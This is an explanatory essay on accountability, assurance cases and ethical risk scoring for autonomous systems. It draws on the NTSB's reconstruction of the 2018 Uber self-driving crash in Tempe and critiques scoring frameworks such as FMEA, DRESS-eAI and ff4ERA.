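If a driverless car injures a child whom its cameras missed, the parents will want someone to explain why and put it right. They want accountability, which is a relation between people or organisations. A is accountable to B for something if B can require A to explain it, judge the explanation and impose consequences. "The developer is accountable" is therefore incomplete until someone adds to whom, for what, and with what consequences if the explanation is inadequate. For example, the driverless shuttle's safety manager might be accountable to the town's transport authority for pedestrians the shuttle fails to detect, and the authority could suspend the service.

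People often use "accountability" for three other things:

- **Responsibility** means having a task or having brought something about. The engineer who chose the shuttle's detection threshold is responsible for that choice even if nobody ever asks about it.
- **Liability** is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. An insurer can settle a claim without explaining anything.
- **Transparency** means that others can find out what happened. A company could publish all its logs and still answer to nobody.

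Learned components make it harder to say who should answer for what a system did. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can fairly be held to account. It cites four forms: nobody is to blame, nobody can explain the outcome to the people affected, nobody answers to the public, or nobody feels obliged to prevent the harm. The paper argues that avoiding these gaps requires at least one person with both decisive control over the outcome and an informed understanding of it.

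### Checks in place of a unit

Engineers can express a miss rate as a percentage and risk as deaths per hour, but accountability has no natural unit. Adding up scores for the things it depends on wouldn't work either, because an excellent record of a decision can't make up for the lack of anyone with the power to act on it. A team could measure the share of hazards that have a named owner, but a score of 100% would mean little if the owners were junior staff who couldn't delay a launch.

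An inspector can still check whether the main conditions for accountability are in place:

| Condition | Evidence to ask for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each hazard | A person's name in the hazard log, and that person's confirmation | The log names a department, or someone who has left |
| Traceable decisions | Who chose the detection threshold, when and on what evidence | Nobody knows where the threshold came from |
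| Logs that allow reconstruction | A replay of a past trip from the recorded data | The data stop just before a near miss |
| Authority to stop operation | A drill, or a record of someone stopping the service | The hazard's owner needs permission from the manager who set the launch date |

Each of the four conditions can become a requirement that a system or its operator either meets or fails to meet. Meeting them all doesn't guarantee accountability, because somebody outside the company still has to ask questions and be able to impose consequences.

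### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

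| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The system switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | It classed her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classed her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
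| 1.2 | 43.2 | It recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator began to steer |

The system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object, and couldn't predict her path. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system reported no faults during the trip, so this was the kind of failure that ISO 21448 is meant to cover, which occurs without a malfunction.

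Uber added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. If braking within the system's limits could not prevent a collision after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. It relied on the operator instead. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. It needed about 21 metres to stop at the braking rate police measured for that road. Full braking at that moment might have stopped the car just in time, and would at least have made the impact much less severe.

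The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two radar systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with this braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Uber did best on logging. The records contradicted the operator's statement to investigators that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet had recorded no input at the time, while her phone had been streaming a television show for the entire trip. But a log of a network's outputs doesn't show what caused them, and the published data don't explain why the labels kept changing. Appicharla (2025), in *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, criticises the investigators for not examining the learning algorithms or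 asking whether gaps in the training data were the cause.

Uber did much worse on ownership. The division that ran the tests had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had a safety manager's duties, so the same person was in charge of running the tests and judging whether they were safe. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that companies avoid a similar conflict by managing development and testing separately, so that testers can independently correct the developers' course.

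Uber's decision to use one operator per car was traceable but poor. Until autumn 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat and took notes. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, saying that a new tablet had made note-taking easier and that the company wanted to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). Uber brought back the second person after the crash, set up a separate safety department, and allowed any employee in the division to request a halt to testing over safety concerns.

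### Where responsibility fell

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their inattention, all stemming from an inadequate safety culture. It also cited as factors Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

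Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly settled with the family, according to Streetsblog SF (2019). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The criminal penalty fell on someone who had no say in the braking design or the decision to remove her colleague.

Appicharla argues that safety experts tend to overestimate the operator's part in such accidents and underestimate the technology's. That is a fair warning, since Uber's engineers expected their system to make mistakes and made a human the main safeguard. But the operator was also accountable, because she was watching a show against company rules and could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. Her responsibility did not rule out holding Uber to account too.

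The larger failure was that Uber had to answer to hardly anyone before the crash. Arizona didn't require developers to apply for permission to test with an operator on board, and reporting to the federal regulator, NHTSA, was voluntary. The NTSB recommended that both Arizona and NHTSA require developers to submit safety plans or assessments and then evaluate them. Its covering letter asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days (NTSB, 2019), and NHTSA replied after 86 (NHTSA, 2020). NHTSA had to reply, but the NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations.

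### When a human supervisor is a control

Companies often list a human supervisor as a control, meaning something that prevents a hazard from causing harm. The supervisor can only do this if

time from first sign of danger to last useful moment ≥ time to notice + time to decide + time to act

In Tempe, the road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres from the crash site. It needed 22 metres to stop, which left 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, to notice Herzberg and start braking. The NTSB's figure is 1.9 seconds, which it gets by subtracting the braking time from the time to impact. This understates the time available, because a braking car covers less ground than one at full speed. The careful driver in UNECE's guidance needs 1.15 seconds to react to a car cutting in. A pedestrian at night is harder to notice, but an attentive operator would probably have had enough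 time. When the operator looked up, the car was about 18 metres away and needed 20 to stop, so even an instant reaction would not have stopped it in time.

The supervisor also needs information. The system gave no alert when it detected the emergency. It sounded one a second later, leaving the operator 0.2 seconds to react.

The problem was the operator's inattention, not her training. Uber's course lasted three weeks and included dummy pedestrians on a closed track, and she had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. People are poor at monitoring automation, and the more rarely it fails, the less likely they are to notice when it does. The NTSB calls this automation complacency.

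Improving a system can therefore make its supervisor less effective. Suppose a system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and its supervisor catches 99% of the misses, leaving one pedestrian in 100,000 in danger. Engineers then improve the system until it misses only one in 10,000, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 90% of the misses, so one pedestrian in 100,000 is still in danger. A team that tested the supervisor with the old system and assumed the same performance with the new one would expect only one pedestrian in a million to be in danger.

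An operator's attention can be measured. The Tempe operator spent 34% of her time looking down while the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, longer than the 2.6 seconds she would have had available to react. A company could use that kind of calculation to set a limit on glance length. It could also measure how early alerts arrive, how quickly operators take over on a test track, and what share of staged faults they notice.

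Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But it kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody could tell whether the 18 came from 20 checks or 2,000. After the crash it installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports it to a supervisor.

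Mao and colleagues propose writing human oversight into software requirements by specifying where human judgement applies, how people review or override a decision, and how accountability is maintained. For the shuttle, one requirement might be that a remote supervisor receives an alert at least four seconds before it is too late for braking to help. If the camera system can't give that much warning, the designers shouldn't count the supervisor as a control for that hazard. In a user study, experts rated requirements written with the researchers' method higher on six of seven aspects of quality, but most participants were students and nobody has yet tested the method on a real industrial project.

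### Assurance cases

Someone still has to explain why the logs, tests and controls are together enough to accept the system. Engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, they call it a safety case. British offshore operators have had to produce safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, and ISO 26262 requires them for cars.

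Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. They start with a main claim and break it down until evidence can support each part. The main claim about the shuttle might be that it is acceptably safe on its route by day and under street lighting. Two supporting claims would be that the camera system reports at least 99.995% of pedestrians in time and that the shuttle stops within 10.5 metres. The evidence would be 60,000 encounters without a miss and a set of brake tests. A critic could accept the brake tests but reject the claim about the camera because nearly all the encounters took place by day. The diagram makes a weak step easier to find, but it can't reveal a hazard that everyone has overlooked.

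### The ethics assurance argument

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template, called PRAISE, for using the same method to argue that a system is ethically acceptable. PRAISE uses the four principles of medical ethics, but gives justice priority over doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. It adds transparency as a fifth principle, which supports the other four by giving people the information they need to judge the argument.

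The main claim is that using the system for its intended purpose and in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues define this to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Three parts of the argument each produce a table, or matrix, covering the groups affected:

- **Benefit:** what each group gains, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to them.
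- **Risk:** what could harm each group, how likely that is and how severe it would be.
- **Autonomy:** whether the system manipulates or deceives people, responds to things they care about, allows informed consent, and lets them stop or avoid it.

The team must also plan to monitor benefits and hazards for as long as the system is in use.

The justice argument then rests on a comparison of the three matrices. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for very little benefit must get more benefit or compensation. The system must not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, experts and representatives of the people affected go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium.

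The worked example is an imaginary robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The table gives some of the entries for three groups.

| Group | Benefits | Risks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Someone alone at night may not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party |
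| Pedestrians and residents | Safer vehicles, cleaner air | Injury, biased detection, being filmed | They need a way to stop or avoid a malfunctioning car |
| Human taxi drivers | None listed | Loss of work | No specific constraint listed |

An ordinary safety case would probably leave out the taxi drivers, because the service doesn't threaten to injure them in particular. Under PRAISE, the service isn't acceptable until someone compensates them, for instance through retraining, because they bear a risk and gain nothing. Acceptance could also depend on the council publishing air-quality data and reviewing the service if air quality falls below an agreed threshold. This condition is close to a proper criterion because it has a measure, a limit and a body that has to act.

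Most of the template is less definite. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy or constraints on autonomy, or how much of each is tolerable. The template also depends heavily on the word "reasonably". If a taxi driver rejects an offer of retraining, someone has to judge whether the objection is reasonable, and filling in a matrix can't replace that judgement. PRAISE is most useful for finding neglected groups and making trade-offs explicit.

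It also leaves out responsibility, which Porter and colleagues consider too complex, especially in law, to cover in the same argument. They expect a separate argument about responsibility to connect to this one later. The autonomy part comes closest to addressing responsibility, with a warning against making a car's occupants "moral crumple zones", people blamed for things they had little control over. For now, a company could complete an ethics case without naming anyone who must answer for it if its claims turn out to be false.

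### Confirmation bias and paperwork

A team that writes an assurance case sets out to show that its system is acceptable, and people who look for support for a conclusion tend to find it. A long, orderly document can also make weak evidence look stronger. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

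Ethics cases may be even more vulnerable, since a brake test can show that an engineer is wrong more clearly than a consultation can show that a company is. Porter and colleagues warn against using their template as a checklist or letting the most powerful parties dominate the discussion. They want the most vulnerable groups to take part, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what the company could justify to everyone affected. These safeguards are sensible, but an ethicist paid by the company may not be very independent, and the researchers have not yet tried the template on a real system.

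A more direct remedy is to ask someone outside the team to look for evidence against each claim. If Uber had written a safety case claiming that its operators would intervene in an emergency, a reviewer could have looked for counterexamples in a random sample of the video Uber already had. The reviewer also needs the authority to delay the tests, or the team may file the objection and continue testing.

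Appicharla considers confirmation bias one of the main lessons of the Uber crash, because safety specialists settled on operator error and neglected evidence against the technology. This is plausible but hard to establish from an accident report, since bad decisions can also come from haste or a tight budget. Looking for contrary evidence would help whichever of these was the cause.

### Dividing the work of managing risk

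Companies that develop general-purpose AI models face the same organisational problem as Uber's test division. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, interprets the part of the EU's code that deals with it. The code tells providers of the most capable models to assign four kinds of responsibility for large-scale risks:

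- **Oversight:** supervising how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks themselves.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and keeping track of their work.
- **Assurance:** checking whether the arrangements are adequate, for example through an internal audit.

The people who hold these roles must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a healthy risk culture. The study draws on a legal analysis and practice from other safety-critical industries to produce priorities and a detailed checklist for assigning the roles. Dividing the work this way would rule out an arrangement like Uber's, in which one manager both ran the tests and judged their safety.

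Following the code helps a provider show that it complies with the AI Act, but according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance that officially published standards do. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 12 providers a median score of 20% for risk governance. None had a central function to coordinate risk management, eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. The zeros are more informative than the median because they point to specific gaps a company can fix, such as a missing auditor. However, a company could also have scored zero because its published framework didn't mention its auditor. That should become less likely now that the code requires frameworks to describe who holds each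 role.

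## Ethical risk scores and the case against them

Accountability, dignity, autonomy and trust have no natural units. Some methods put a number on such concerns anyway, so that a company can decide which to deal with first. An ethical risk score combines people's judgements about a concern, usually including how serious the harm would be and how likely it is. Engineers have long used similar scores for mechanical failures, and ethical risk scores inherit some of the old problems with those scores.

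### Multiplying ranks

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product could fail and the effects of each failure. AIAG (2019), an American car industry association, describes it as the industry's most commonly used method of risk analysis. In the traditional version, engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (where 10 means hardest to detect), then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

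Suppose the shuttle's designers use this method for ethical concerns. They rate the risk of missing a child at 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection. They rate the risk of jolting passengers by braking for shadows at 3, 6 and 5. Both products are 90, although the first failure could kill someone and the second would cause a bruise at worst. Altogether, 21 combinations of ratings give 90.

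The ratings are also the wrong kind of number to multiply. As Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, they are only labels for ranked classes such as "moderate" and "high". The distances between them have no meaning. Multiplication treats severity 4 as twice as bad as severity 2, but nobody has shown that it is.

Renumbering the severity ranks can change which concern gets priority. Suppose one concern has severity 2 and occurrence 5, and another has severity 3 and occurrence 3. The products are 10 and 9, so the first concern gets priority. If the team then renames severity 3 as 4 and moves any higher ranks up by one, the severities are still in the same order, and neither concern has changed. But the second concern's product is now 4 × 3 = 12, which puts it ahead of the first.

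Ranks can mislead even when nobody multiplies them. In an example Krisper takes from Cox and colleagues, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, the small leak would be a medium risk and the large one a high risk, even though the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much.

Defenders of the risk priority number reply that it sets priorities and was never meant to measure risk. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* makes this point, and its 2018 appendix on the method recommends working on a failure scored 900 before one scored 30. That advice is sound, because a failure can only reach 900 with two ratings of 10 and one of 9. The advice is less useful in the middle of the scale, where a score of 90 may represent a child's death or a bruise. The *PTCOG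 Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a medical risk assessment that uses the method, acknowledges that it isn't reliable for setting priorities either.

The car industry has largely accepted the criticism. AIAG (2008) advised against using the product as the main way to assess risk and against setting thresholds on it. The 2019 handbook, which AIAG wrote with its German counterpart, replaced the product with a table of three priority levels, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*. The software company PTC explains that the table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. Somebody still has to decide which combinations count as high priority, but anyone can read that decision in the table.

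### A questionnaire with 150 questions

DRESS-eAI, a method for assessing ethical risks in organisations, relies on a survey instead of a product. Felländer, Rebane and colleagues, all affiliated with the AI Sustainability Center in Stockholm, presented it in *Achieving a Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* (2021). They list eight risks: intrusion on privacy, discrimination, loss of autonomy, social exclusion, physical harm, poor information security, misinformation, and loss of access to public services.

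The method has six phases. A team describes the system, answers the survey, ranks possible harms, chooses countermeasures and the people responsible for them, consults those affected, and finally reviews the results with a second survey. The survey has more than 150 questions, divided among roles such as engineers, lawyers and communications staff. The possible answers are yes, in progress, not sure and no. The answers show where the organisation is weak, for example in accountability or data quality. The team then places each possible harm on a heat map by likelihood and severity.

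One trial assessed a system that used 64 pieces of information to predict how far job seekers were from finding work. The assessment identified nine harms that were both likely and severe. The organisation changed the caseworkers' interface, added explanations of the system's output and set up a permanent ethics group. The other trial concerned a planned system for detecting tax fraud. A year later, that organisation had an AI ethics policy.

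These results suggest that the survey can get people to act on neglected problems, but they don't show that the systems became fairer. The first trial began with a concern about discrimination against foreign-born women, but the account of it gives no figures on how the system treated them before or after the changes.

Like documentation requirements for AI models, the survey mostly records whether an organisation has done something, not how well it did it. A team can truthfully say that it tested whether its model's error rates differ between groups, even if the results were bad. Felländer and colleagues warn that repeated self-assessment can wrongly confirm that it works, so they also collect comments from the people involved.

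Rewording a question could also change an organisation's results. One question originally asked whether the team had an automated process for checking data. The researchers meant it to reveal a lack of human oversight, but respondents misread it, so the new version asks about an automated process "with human oversight". The researchers also spread the questions equally across the causes and safeguards they had identified, which is a judgement that each deserves the same attention.

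### Scoring a patient's refusal

*ff4ERA* (2025), a framework from Italian universities published in August 2025, produces a number for each ethical risk. Its example is an imaginary care robot that brings a patient her medicine. The patient refuses it, and the robot has to decide whether to try again or accept her decision. The method has six steps:

1. **List the risks and their causes.** The researchers consider physical harm, violation of autonomy and loss of trust. For physical harm, the robot uses ratings from 1 to 10 for the severity of the patient's condition, her mental state, her blood pressure and her temperature.
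2. **Calculate a level for each risk.** Fuzzy logic lets something belong partly to a category. A severity of 8, for instance, counts as 0.6 "high", and a temperature rating of 9 as 0.75 "high". One rule states that physical harm is high if severity, blood pressure or temperature is high. The software applies each rule to the degree that its conditions hold, combines the results and gets a level of 78%.
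3. **Add certainty factors.** Experts state how much they trust the inputs and the rule. For physical harm, the strongest input has a factor of 0.79 and the rule 0.8, which gives 0.79 × 0.8 = 0.632.
4. **Set weights.** An expert compares the risks two at a time. Here physical harm is three times as important as autonomy and five times as important as trust, and autonomy is three times as important as trust. The method treats each judgement as a range, such as 2 to 4, and turns them all into weights that add up to 1.
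5. **Multiply.** The score is the level × the certainty × the weight.
6. **Vary the inputs** to see how the score responds.

The table gives the published results. The last column uses corrected weights, explained below.

| Risk | Level (%) | Certainty | Weight | Published score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 | 31.0 |
| Violation of autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 | 4.3 |
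| Loss of trust | 65 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 | 3.7 |

The researchers conclude that preventing physical harm should have the highest priority, and this result holds when they add random variation to the expert's comparisons 500 times. Their ranking of trust above autonomy does not hold, because the published weights contain arithmetic errors. To find the weight for autonomy, the researchers multiply its three comparisons (1/3, 1 and 3) and take the cube root. The result should be 1, but they give 1.15. With this and similar errors corrected, the weights are about 0.63 for preventing physical harm, 0.26 for autonomy and 0.11 for trust. Autonomy also ranks above trust in the five sample results they print from their own simulation.

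The errors also affect the check on whether the expert's judgements are consistent. If physical harm is three times as important as autonomy, and autonomy three times as important as trust, then physical harm should be nine times as important as trust, not five. The method allows an inconsistency ratio of up to 0.10. The researchers report 0.69 and say that the expert's judgements may need revision, but use them anyway. The correct ratio is about 0.03, which is within the limit.

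A corrected version could fix all this, but the way the formula handles certainty is a more basic problem. A risk that nobody understands has a certainty of zero, so it gets the same score as no risk. If the certainty for physical harm fell to 0.1, its score would be about 4.5, below the published score for loss of trust, and the robot would give less weight to a patient's life because it had less information about her condition.

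For autonomy, the certainty factor has the opposite fault. It measures how sure the experts are that the risk is low, so if they were completely sure, the risk score would rise from 4.57 to 7.05.

The sensitivity tests raise further doubts. The researchers' own criteria require a sound method to give a higher score when any input rises. But the physical harm score falls as the patient's condition goes from mild to moderate, and recovers only when the condition becomes severe. The score falls because the rule for medium harm lowers the average. The researchers suggest adjusting the categories to prevent this, but still list the criterion as satisfied.

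They also varied all the inputs at once, in 6,144 runs, to see which affect the physical harm score most. In their table, the certainty factor accounts for 25% of the variation and the weight for 16%, but in their text the figures are 20% for the certainty factor and 27% for the weight. On the table's figures, these two expert judgements have a larger direct effect (42%) than the four facts about the patient (34%). The case study had only one expert, who was hypothetical. The shares depend on the ranges the researchers chose to test, but they show how much of a precise-looking score can come from opinion.

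Even a flawless score wouldn't determine what the robot should do. Accepting the patient's refusal can lead to physical harm, while overriding it violates the patient's autonomy. Scores of 28 for the harm and 5 for the violation seem to favour insisting, but a patient who understands the danger may still have the right to refuse.

### Values without an exchange rate

Other methods have a similar structure. The *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) gives the general form: rate how well each action respects each value, weight the ratings, combine them, and choose the action with the highest score. *AURA* (2025), a framework for AI agents, suggests weights such as 50% for universal factors, 40% for the rules of a particular field and 10% for the specific action. An objection to all such methods runs as follows:

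1. A weighted score lets a gain in one value make up for a loss in another, at a rate that the weights determine.
2. For some pairs of values, there is no correct rate.
3. A weighted score for those values therefore depends on a rate that somebody made up.

ff4ERA doesn't add its three scores together, but it compares them on one scale, which also requires a rate. The disagreement is mostly about the second premise. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to defend something like it in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par": they matter to a similar degree, but neither is better and they aren't equal either.

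Suppose a care home can't decide between a robot that respects every refusal and one that keeps its patients healthier. If the two robots were equally good, a slightly quieter motor in one would settle the choice. For most people it wouldn't, which suggests they weren't weighing two equal quantities. Chang was writing about one person's choices, and Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, where people have to negotiate the choice as well as think it through.

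Alan Thomas (2023), a philosopher at the University of York, goes further in the talk *Weightless Reasons*, concluding that the idea of weighing reasons is a metaphor that cannot be saved. An autonomous system might follow a list of moral principles that normally apply but have exceptions, and weighing seems a natural way to settle conflicts between them. The system would give each conflicting principle a weight and follow the heavier one.

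That conclusion seems too strong for engineering as a whole. An operator who applies ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") compares lives with money, and few people think that every safety measure is worth any price. But the second premise only needs to be true of some values, and a competent patient's right to refuse treatment is a plausible example. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), on a method related to ff4ERA, advises developers to concentrate on recognising ethical risks rather than on the ethical theories behind them. This is practical advice for listing risks, but it doesn't help with weighting them, because the theories differ on whether a large enough health benefit can outweigh a patient's refusal.

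### Harms that nobody can score yet

Another objection is that people can rate a harm only if they have identified it and have some idea of what would count as an instance of it. New technology can cause harms that fail one or both conditions, and more data about the harms already listed won't necessarily reveal the missing ones. A score therefore covers only part of the risk, and its precision may make people forget the rest.

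For example, families might visit less often once a care robot is in the house. The designers may not foresee this, and if they do, they may disagree about whether fewer visits are a harm or a welcome relief for exhausted relatives. Dobbe and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty, which a system can reduce by learning more about the world, and indeterminacy, where people have no agreed standard for it to learn. Counting visits would reduce uncertainty about how often families come, but it would not settle whether fewer visits are a harm.

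Fuzzy logic doesn't remove the indeterminacy. In ff4ERA, a patient with a competence rating of 4 is 0.25 "low" and 0.5 "medium". This avoids sudden jumps between categories, but someone still had to choose where each category begins and ends. Dobbe and colleagues argue that treating values as fuzzy postpones such questions and leaves them to designers or the people affected.

The objection is right about the limits of scores, but it applies to other methods too. A committee that discusses risks without numbers will overlook harms that none of its members has thought of. The objection does rule out treating an unscored harm as if it had a score of zero. A team can keep a separate list of concerns it doesn't yet know how to rate, and record who will look into them.

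### The politics of what to count

Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) make a broader case in *Beyond the Triplet*. The triplet in the title is the usual engineering definition of risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They argue that risk assessment is political, in the sense that it helps to settle how people live together. Their argument has roughly four steps:

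1. Before anyone can calculate a risk, someone has to choose which harms, which people and what period to include.
2. The facts about the hazard do not determine these choices.
3. The choices affect who gets protection and who has to bear the harm.
4. Choices of this kind are political, so technical expertise alone can't justify them.

The first two steps are hard to deny. A chemical store, for example, could explode, pollute the groundwater, slowly poison its neighbours or damage nearby infrastructure. An assessment that covers only explosions will miss any danger to people who drink from a well. Troxell and colleagues want assessments to consider how harm is distributed, when it occurs, whether people agreed to the exposure and have a say in it, and which kinds of harm may still be unknown.

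The list of eight risks behind DRESS-eAI involved similar choices. It doesn't include loss of work or damage to the environment. Eighteen organisations, including Google, Microsoft and two human rights groups, took part in the workshops that identified the causes of risk. None specifically represented job seekers, whom the system in the first trial sorted into categories.

Troxell and colleagues say that better assessments need the rigour of probability and that experts should keep their leading role in technical matters, so the fourth step is not a claim that hazards are invented or that probability is merely ideology. But they object to consulting the public only after the experts have finished, because the people affected may know of harms that belong in the analysis. Dobbe and colleagues want channels for people to object at every stage of development, with the option of not building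 the system at all.

They also raise a problem that better scoring can't fix. A company that calls something a "risk" may gain time for a long analysis while the danger remains. The dispute then turns to whether the risk is acceptable, and critics may have to prove that it isn't. A detailed ethical score could help a company in this way even if every number in it were reasonable.

### What can be said for scores

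The defence of trajectory planners with explicit weights applies here too. People who refuse to put numbers on values still trade one against another, but they hide the trade-offs. If the care robot asks a patient three times and then calls a nurse, its programmers have decided how much pestering she should put up with for the sake of her health, even if they never discussed it.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks they can avoid the choice by avoiding numbers. It is weaker against the view that some values have no exchange rate, since people can choose between two values without having a rate in mind. Programmers can also make a trade-off visible without a weight. The rule "Ask at most three times, then call a nurse" is as easy to inspect as a weight of 0.28, and much easier for a patient to understand.

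Philippe Valoggia of the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology offers a different defence. Privacy engineers usually work towards goals such as confidentiality and transparency. According to Valoggia, there is no well-established way to measure these goals, and it is often unclear how much each contributes to people's rights. Specialists also tend to focus on their own goal and lose sight of the person they are meant to protect. He would start from the risks to people's rights instead, and argues that this makes it possible to specify and measure requirements that have no natural unit. EU data protection law already requires a similar assessment for some uses of personal data.

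Valoggia is right that a ranking doesn't require a unit. Most people would agree that leaking someone's medical records is worse than leaking their postcode, even though nobody can say how many times worse. But the argument supports ranking more than measurement, and Valoggia acknowledges that the risk model still has to be defined.

Krisper draws the opposite lesson from the failings of ranks and proposes replacing them with real quantities, each with a range to show its uncertainty. This is clearly better for fuel leaks and injuries. It would have put the two leaks in the right order, and it is how engineers derived the shuttle's permitted miss rate. But autonomy has no unit like pounds of fuel, so for such values the team has to settle for ranks or leave them unscored.

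### Sorting concerns and certifying systems

It is reasonable to use scores to decide which concerns to investigate first. A company with 200 ethical concerns can't investigate them all in the same week, and a rough order is better than starting with whichever concern a manager pushed hardest. A mistake in the order usually only delays an investigation, provided that low-scoring concerns stay on the list and the team promptly reviews anything that could kill someone, whatever its score.

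A team can use ranks to order some concerns without multiplying anything. If one concern ranks higher than another for both severity and likelihood, it should come first, and no relabelling can change that. If one is more severe and the other more likely, as in both of the earlier examples with products, the ranks don't determine the order and the team has to discuss it. Scores can also reveal disagreements. If one reviewer gives autonomy a weight of 0.1 and another gives it 0.5, they can discuss the difference before the robot is used with a patient.

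Scores are not a sound basis for certifying a system as acceptable. A physical harm score of 28.25 doesn't correspond to any number of injuries, so an authority would have no reason to set the limit at 20 rather than 30. A developer could also improve a score without protecting anyone. The shuttle's designers could cut the score for missing a child from 90 to 36 by improving the detection rating from 5 to 2, even if the shuttle were just as likely to hit a child and cause the same harm.

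An authority needs to decide separately what is acceptable for each kind of harm. It can limit how often injuries occur, as in aviation. For cases where a patient refuses medicine, the authority could forbid the robot to hide the medicine in food and require the robot to call a nurse after the third refusal. An inspector can test both rules without knowing how many points a refusal is worth.

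## Building ethical requirements into the safety process

A rule such as "call a nurse after the third refusal" protects a patient only if someone writes it into the robot's requirements, tests it and checks that it still works after software updates. Safety engineers already do this for physical dangers, using a hazard log that records each hazard with its controls, its owner and the evidence that the controls work. A company can enter ethical harms in the same log or leave them to a separate ethics review.

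### One process or two

The main argument for a single process for safety and ethics is that safety engineers can usually get a design changed, while ethics reviewers often can't. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Four of the companies had formal ethics reviews, but the people who spotted the risks often worked outside the product teams and had to persuade those teams to act. One analyst said the work earns no revenue and can delay a launch.

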